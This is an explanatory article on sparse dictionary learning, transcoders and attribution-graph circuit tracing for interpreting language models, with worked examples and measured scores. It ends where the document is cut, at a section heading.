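# Sparse dictionary features and the explanation of long, compositional prompts in language models

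## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for making the internal activity of a language model readable. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The method rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features", which people can often name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal terms or an apostrophe. Its best-known successes are on prompts of a few dozen words that ask for a fact. Prompts of many hundreds of words, whose answers depend on combining several facts or instructions, are harder to explain this way, for several possible reasons.

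### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, which does no processing of its own.

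Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Writing $x_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$, and lightly simplifying the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one layer does this:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_t;\, x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

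The sum runs over attention heads. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, copies some information from the residual streams of the heavily weighted tokens, and adds it to the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. It passes the token's vector through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

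An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at every layer, and an ordinary dictionary describes each one separately. A fact in the opening sentence can reach the answer at the end only through attention, which moves information from one token's activations to another's. A list of what each activation contains therefore doesn't show how that information got there.

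### Concepts as directions, and more of them than dimensions

The method assumes two hypotheses. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$, where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the directions of concepts 1, 2, … and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the strengths with which they are present. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

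How far this holds depends on which concepts one picks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all of a network's features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false as it stands, since language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute. The survey also describes an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello. A linear classifier could tell whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy, but it reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours", so the information was linear, though not in the terms researchers first tried. Another result in the survey is more relevant to unusual prompts. In two models, researchers found linear representations for relations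 whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but found none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It explains why most neurons have no single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a model with two dimensions was given five features to store. When all five were usually active, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of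 opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The textbook treatment *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the expected interference depends both on the angles between directions and on how often the other features are present. Superposition therefore relies on few concepts occurring together. This condition may fail at a token where attention has gathered material from many sentences, though that is an inference from the theory and needs testing on real models. Some researchers doubt that superposition is the right picture at all. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a faithful and readable decomposition would be useful whether or not the hypothesis is true.

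### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on millions or billions of activations while leaving the language model itself unchanged. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

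Here $x$ is an activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Each $d_i$ is a direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The number $f_i(x)$ tells how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of these numbers to zero. A feature is thus a direction together with a rule, which the encoder supplies, for when it is active. (Many papers call features "latents".) Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in most versions, a penalty on using many features:

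$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

This loss trains the SAE only to reconstruct activations like those from its training text. It doesn't use human labels or the model's answer.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild any vector in infinitely many ways, so an SAE must be trained to choose a sparse one. The earliest SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$, with $\sigma$ set to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. L1 penalises the strength of active features as well as their number, so the SAE underestimates their strength, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a single feature should have the value 1 and $\lambda = 1$, minimising $(1-f)^2 + f$ gives $f = \tfrac12$, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

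TopK removes the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that it gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity. Its drawback is that every token gets $k$ features, whether it is a comma or a word whose activation combines information from much of the prompt.

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, rather than the $k$ largest for each token. In one SAE trained this way, they found a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from typical batches replaces the comparison across the batch.

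JumpReLU, as described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which is learned during training. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active features regardless of their strength, which avoids shrinkage. The gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so the method estimates a、training gradient from values close to the threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still compares these two with plain ReLU and a nested variant of BatchTopK.

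### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries and a dictionary has three features, each with a direction of length 1. The directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ for "French", $d_2 = (0, 1)$ for "city", and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for "Paris". The activation to explain is $x = (3, 4)$.

The two exact descriptions are $3d_1 + 4d_2$ ("French" and "city") and $5d_3$ ("Paris"). The second uses one feature instead of two and has an L1 penalty of 5 instead of 7, so it is better on both measures.

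Suppose the encoder tries to find that answer using the three directions as its weights, with no biases. It takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5. Plain ReLU keeps all three values, so the reconstruction is $3d_1 + 4d_2 + 5d_3 = (6, 8)$, which is twice too large. An encoder bias of −4 sets the first two features to zero but also reduces the third to 1, and the reconstruction shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5 and reconstructs $(3, 4)$ exactly, as does JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5. Thresholds help because they can turn off weak features without reducing the strength of the ones that remain.

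Suppose the model in this example had in fact encoded "French" with strength 3 and "city" with strength 4, perhaps because the prompt is about Lyon. The vector would be the same, and the SAE would still activate its "Paris" feature. Sparsity favours one composite feature over two separate ones, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, lists this merging of independent concepts among the known problems of sparsity as a training goal. Different combinations of concepts are much less likely to produce the same vector in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but the risk grows with the number of concepts active together.

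### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active per token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range because earlier work found the most interpretable features there. A low L0 does not by itself make a dictionary useful. An infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature, reaching an L0 of 1 with no reconstruction error but without explaining anything about the activations.

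Normalised error makes reconstruction errors comparable. Gao and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than the guess. Others call this ratio the fraction of variance unexplained. If the average activation in the example above is $(0, 0)$, the guess has an error of 25. The biased encoder has an error of 16, so its normalised error is $16/25 = 0.64$. The plain ReLU encoder has a normalised error of 1.

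Neither number tells whether the missing part mattered. For that, researchers run the language model with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and look at how much worse its predictions get. With $H$ for the model's average prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{reconstruction}} - H_{\text{zero}}}{H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. If the model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10.0 with zeros and to 2.4 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 95%.

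The share of loss recovered makes an SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction compares well. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained from scratch with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an SAE's directions are the model's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions could move only slightly from random starting points. The restricted versions came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on loss-based measures and sometimes beat them.

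### Naming features

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but have no names. The standard way to name one is to collect passages on which it is active and identify what they share. Since dictionaries have thousands or millions of features, language models do most of the naming. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads samples that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then predicts from the description alone how active the feature will be on other samples, and the feature's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. One early feature, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was no help in predicting its activity.

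Scores of this kind are too high for broad names. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" earns a high score, although most uses of the word do not activate the unit. Detecting this problem requires finding text that fits the name but does not activate the feature, which takes a lot of computation when a large model has to make the predictions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked that their chosen features were active on the right material, but reported that it was difficult to measure how reliably a feature responds whenever its concept appears. Because a name summarizes the texts that someone collected, it is a hypothesis when the feature is active in a very different text.

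An SAE describes what an activation contains. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features represent steps in a computation, so researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's answer.

### From one layer to GPT-4

SAEs went from toy models to production models in about eight months. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained them on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and tested them on two-sentence prompts about Alice handing someone a snack. That October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features, and into as many as 131,072 in their largest run. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial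 models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of ten million sampled tokens. In June Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead.

Enthusiasm for SAEs has since cooled. In large comparisons, they did worse than simple baselines at detecting a given concept in a text and at steering a model towards one, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these failures all concern concepts the researcher could name in advance, and that SAEs remain strong at discovering concepts nobody had specified. Explaining a model's answer to a prompt is mostly a task of the second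 kind, because researchers rarely know beforehand which concepts the model used. The negative results therefore do not settle whether dictionaries can explain long prompts.

### Length and composition

"Long, complicated prompt" runs together two properties that can vary separately. Length is the number of tokens. Composition is the degree to which the answer depends on combining parts of the prompt, as opposed to recalling one fact or a short chain of them. Crossing the two gives four cases:

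| | One fact or one topic | Several parts to combine |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" | "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Bob live?" |
| **Long** | A 2,000-word encyclopaedia article about the Eiffel Tower, then "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" | The 2,000-word minutes of a tenants' meeting, in which nine people give their addresses, two announce that they are moving and one offers to host the next meeting, then "In which city will the next meeting take place?" |

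The encyclopaedia prompt is hundreds of times longer than the bare question about the Eiffel Tower, but the task is no more demanding. If a dictionary does worse on the longer prompt, the cause is something that comes with length, such as positions in the text that never occurred in the dictionary's training. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionaries on stretches of 64 tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues used at most 128.

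The prompt about Alice and Bob has a dozen words, all common. Swapping the two cities changes the right answer, but the prompt still contains the same names and places and, pooled over its tokens, quite possibly the same features. The difficulty is in pairing names with cities, and training a dictionary on longer text would not obviously remove it.

The minutes of the tenants' meeting have both properties, along with a good deal of irrelevant talk. Poor results on this prompt and good results on the bare question about the Eiffel Tower would not show which property caused the difference. No known study tests a single dictionary on matched short factual and long compositional prompts, so the comparison has to combine experiments that used different models, dictionaries and texts.

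## What it takes to explain a model's answer to a prompt

The standard for an explanation also differs between those experiments. A researcher who claims that a dictionary explains an answer may mean only that people can name the features active on the prompt. Or the researcher may mean something stronger, either that these features are enough to reproduce the model's computation or that the model reaches its answer by the steps the features describe. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call these standards interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness.

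A dictionary can meet one standard and fail another. A model's own neurons are sufficient, since they carry out the computation, but most of them have no single meaning. A few features with clear names may account for only a small part of an answer. A dictionary with clearly named features can also reproduce the model's outputs but misrepresent the steps that produced them. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different methods.

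Names can also be too broad, as "stop" was for the unit active on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with features that appear to mean "say X", where X is a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

### Replacing part of the model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing to explain why a model favours a particular next token on a particular prompt. An MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one SAE feature on a later one through the MLP depends on everything else in the activation. This makes SAE features hard to trace, so the method replaces the MLP with a transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the influence of one transcoder feature on another splits into a part that varies with the prompt and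 a part that doesn't.

Circuit tracing extends this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single token,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. A feature in layer 3 has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for each of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

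Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders because their features can write to many layers. Models often amplify a concept layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

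The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. This is a hard test of sufficiency, because each layer's errors change the input to the next layer, and the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts.

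That test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, which removed most of the easy cases. Agreement is much higher in other tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own experiments. Match rates are hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used.

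### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original model and record its attention weights, along with the numbers by which it rescales vectors between steps (normalisation denominators). They also record what the CLT missed at every token $t$ and layer $\ell$:

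$$\varepsilon_t^{\ell} = y_t^{\ell} - \hat{y}_t^{\ell}$$

They then hold the attention weights and denominators fixed and add each $\varepsilon_t^{\ell}$ back as a constant. On that prompt, the corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts this exact match with the 50% for the uncorrected replacement.

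The match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence that the dictionary is good. A CLT that always output zero would match just as well, because the constants would then contain the MLPs' entire output. The important question is how much of the answer depends on the constants.

Freezing attention has its own cost: the method shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it.

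### Edges, influence and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. This makes it possible to split the input to a feature exactly into contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph records these contributions. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the likeliest next tokens and the errors $\varepsilon_t^{\ell}$. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

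$$a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is a linear weight. The linear weight adds up all the routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, whether they stay at one token or pass through frozen attention heads.

Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives input from three nodes. One source feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. Another has activation 2 and weight −0.3, so it contributes −0.6. An error node contributes 0.8. The total is 2.2, so the target feature is active. Without the error node the total would be 1.4, below the threshold, so the feature is active partly because of something the dictionary did not capture.

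The full graph is too large for anyone to read. The 18-layer model's CLT has on the order of a hundred active features per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source implementation in *circuit-tracer* and note that the number of active features grows linearly with input length.

To decide what to keep, the method needs a measure of influence that includes indirect routes. It replaces each edge weight with its absolute value and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$. The matrix $A^2$ contains the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is the influence matrix:

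$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry $B_{ts}$ adds up the strengths of all paths from $s$ to $t$, and a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. Taking absolute values makes a feature that suppresses the answer count as much as one that promotes it.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the computation these diagrams cover, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

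### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both in words. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. In symbols, for a graph with one output $o$,

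$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{p} B_{op}}{\sum_{p} B_{op} + \sum_{e} B_{oe}}$$

Here $t$ runs over the features and the output, $I_t$ is the influence of $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself), and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from errors. The index $p$ runs over the prompt's tokens and $e$ over the error nodes.

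Take a graph with a single feature $F$. The output gets 0.8 of its input from $F$ and 0.2 from an error node. $F$ gets 0.75 of its input from the prompt and 0.25 from another error node. The influences on the output are:

| Source | Path | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $F$ | direct | 0.80 |
| Prompt | through $F$ | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Error at the output | direct | 0.20 |
| Error at $F$ | through $F$ | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |

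The replacement score is $0.60/(0.60+0.40) = 0.60$. The output has weight 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from a non-error source, while $F$ has weight 0.8 and gets 0.75 of its input from one, so the completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75)/1.8 \approx 0.78$.

If we insert a feature $G$ of the same quality between the prompt and $F$, $F$ gets 0.75 of its input from $G$, and $G$ gets 0.75 of its input from the prompt. The replacement score falls to $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.45$, even though the dictionary is no worse at any step. Completeness barely changes, at $(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45)/2.4 \approx 0.77$. With five such features in a row, replacement would be 0.19 and completeness 0.76.

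A longer chain of steps is harder to explain fully because each step passes on only part of the traceable influence. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, not measured, and real graphs have many parallel paths. Attention can carry a name across 2,000 tokens in one step, so the calculation gives much more reason to expect trouble with composition than with length alone.

### Measured values

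Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), they built one graph with a CLT and another with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with the per-layer transcoders, but replacement was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths would produce such a gap even if the two dictionaries did equally well at each step, though the dictionaries may also differ in other ways.

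Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes then count as errors. On a prompt asking for an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Raising completeness to 0.87 took 236 nodes. A reader therefore has to choose between an explanation that fits on a page and one that covers most of the computation.

Reconstruction was harder in the larger model. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with an L0 of 88. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many features and an L0 of 235.

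Scores from different studies are difficult to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its CLTs explained only 70–80% of the variance, so better reconstruction alone can't explain the higher scores. Its example prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses "replacement" differently, to mean the share of influence that flows through features already sorted into groups. Ameisen and colleagues averaged their scores over 260 short passages, so their averages aren't direct evidence about long prompts.

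Improving one measure of sufficiency can worsen another. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others replicated and extended circuit tracing on open models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap between the two sets of predictions (KL divergence) shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

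The collaboration also tried "skip" transcoders, which add a linear map to the sparse features. These had lower reconstruction error but generally no better replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear map carries errors from earlier layers forward. This would lower reconstruction error, because the output is right, but a researcher tracing the graph backwards would still arrive at an error.

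### Where the trace stops

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It may show that something at a certain token and layer affected the answer, but it has no label saying what it represents, and the graph doesn't show what caused it. The rest of the graph can still be informative if a few error nodes each contribute a little, but if most of the influence passes through error nodes, that influence can't be traced back any further.

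Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the second situation, in which a model refuses a request to write malicious software even though the request is disguised with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. Where the refusal begins, the graph contains features clearly related to refusal, so the dictionary passes the test of naming there. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show the main step to be explained, which is how the model got from the scrambled text to the refusal.

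The prompt in this example is only about a dozen words long, but it looks unlike ordinary text, so the CLT reconstructs it badly. Error nodes also cause trouble on other prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases they are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

### Whether the model uses the mechanism

A graph with no error nodes at all could still be wrong. Olah demonstrates this with a model that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. The model treats every position separately. Olah trained a transcoder on its inputs and outputs, but made one input unusually common: the list $p$, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. Alongside the expected features for single positions, the transcoder learned one that recognised $p$ as a whole and produced the whole answer:

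$$\hat{y} = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

Sparsity favours this shortcut, just as it favoured "Paris" over "French" and "city". The shortcut gives the right output on $p$, but through a different mechanism from the model's. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature gives the correct (1, 1, 1) in the first three positions. If the third input drops to 0.5, the model returns (1, 1, 0.5), while this feature alone returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). So a memorised feature can fit common text perfectly and still mislead when that text changes slightly. Olah presents the result as preliminary.

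One possible remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the model and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared. This may work less cleanly in real models, where Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobians. If so, a transcoder shouldn't match them exactly.

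The ability to write to many layers improves CLTs' replacement scores, but it can also lead them to skip a model's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests them on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps of the computation.

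Deleting the network's second-layer neuron destroys its answer, so the network does use the step that the CLT skipped. This dictionary is sufficient, and its eight live features are easy to describe, but it is not faithful. The training penalty helps explain why, because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features would have a total of 4. Extending an early feature to later layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating new ones there.

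It is harder to tell whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The paper's longer online version compares graphs for the MIT software licence in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The CLT graph looks like pure memorisation, because most paths run directly from early, word-level features to the answer. The graph from per-layer transcoders also has a group of features that respond to any list of present-tense verbs. Suppressing that group changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

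That intervention is good evidence that the verb-list features matter, and the CLT had no counterpart to them. But the intervention doesn't show that the per-layer graph is right overall. The experimenters acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table and that the per-layer transcoders may have added false intermediate steps. One reader of the online version argued that unfaithfulness only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The experimenters replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently. The disagreement matters less for unusual prompts, because a skipped step is a problem on either view if the shortcut stops working outside the training text.

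Per-layer transcoders also have problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely a transcoder's Jacobian matches that of the MLP it replaces. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, published transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Most of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP came from features that were close copies of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons, but they measured reconstruction, interpretability and graph scores.

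When there is no known mechanism to compare a graph against, researchers usually check it by changing a feature inside the original model and seeing whether the effects match. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This agreement is useful, but the experiments kept attention fixed, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match. The test is therefore informative mainly about indirect effects, where changing one feature alters a second and, through it, a third.

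Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, especially with larger dictionaries.

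## Results on short factual prompts

The best-known success of circuit tracing also depends on changing features inside the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text. The output is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

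### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The researchers built an attribution graph with a CLT and sorted its features by hand into supernodes. The "capital" supernode contains four features that are most active on the exact word "capital", along with some broader features. One of the broader features is active on the Chinese word for a provincial capital, and another on words for "capital" in several languages. A second supernode contains features for Texas. Features near the output raise the probability of particular words, and the researchers named these "say a capital" and "say Austin".

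In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then jointly promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph has direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features, which bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

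The researchers tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. They had fixed the names and groups before measuring any effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

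In a more striking test, the researchers swapped one state's features for another's. They built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt doesn't mention California, so the second step must be able to take its input from whichever state features are active. Swaps to places other than US states also worked, but some required stronger activation.

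The swap doesn't measure how much of the model's usual answer depends on the Texas step, because a strong enough intervention can override a shortcut that normally matters a good deal. The graph also represents the step from Dallas to Texas as an edge between groups of features, without explaining how the model retrieves that fact, which other researchers have studied in more detail. Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model fetched information from the word "Dallas".

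Ameisen and colleagues traced one-step recall in their 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other runs from Michael Jordan features to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and inhibit "football". Suppressing the starting features of either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller one on the other path, as expected from their graph. Even in this simple case the feature labels are imprecise, since one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

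### A chain that the shorter graph hides

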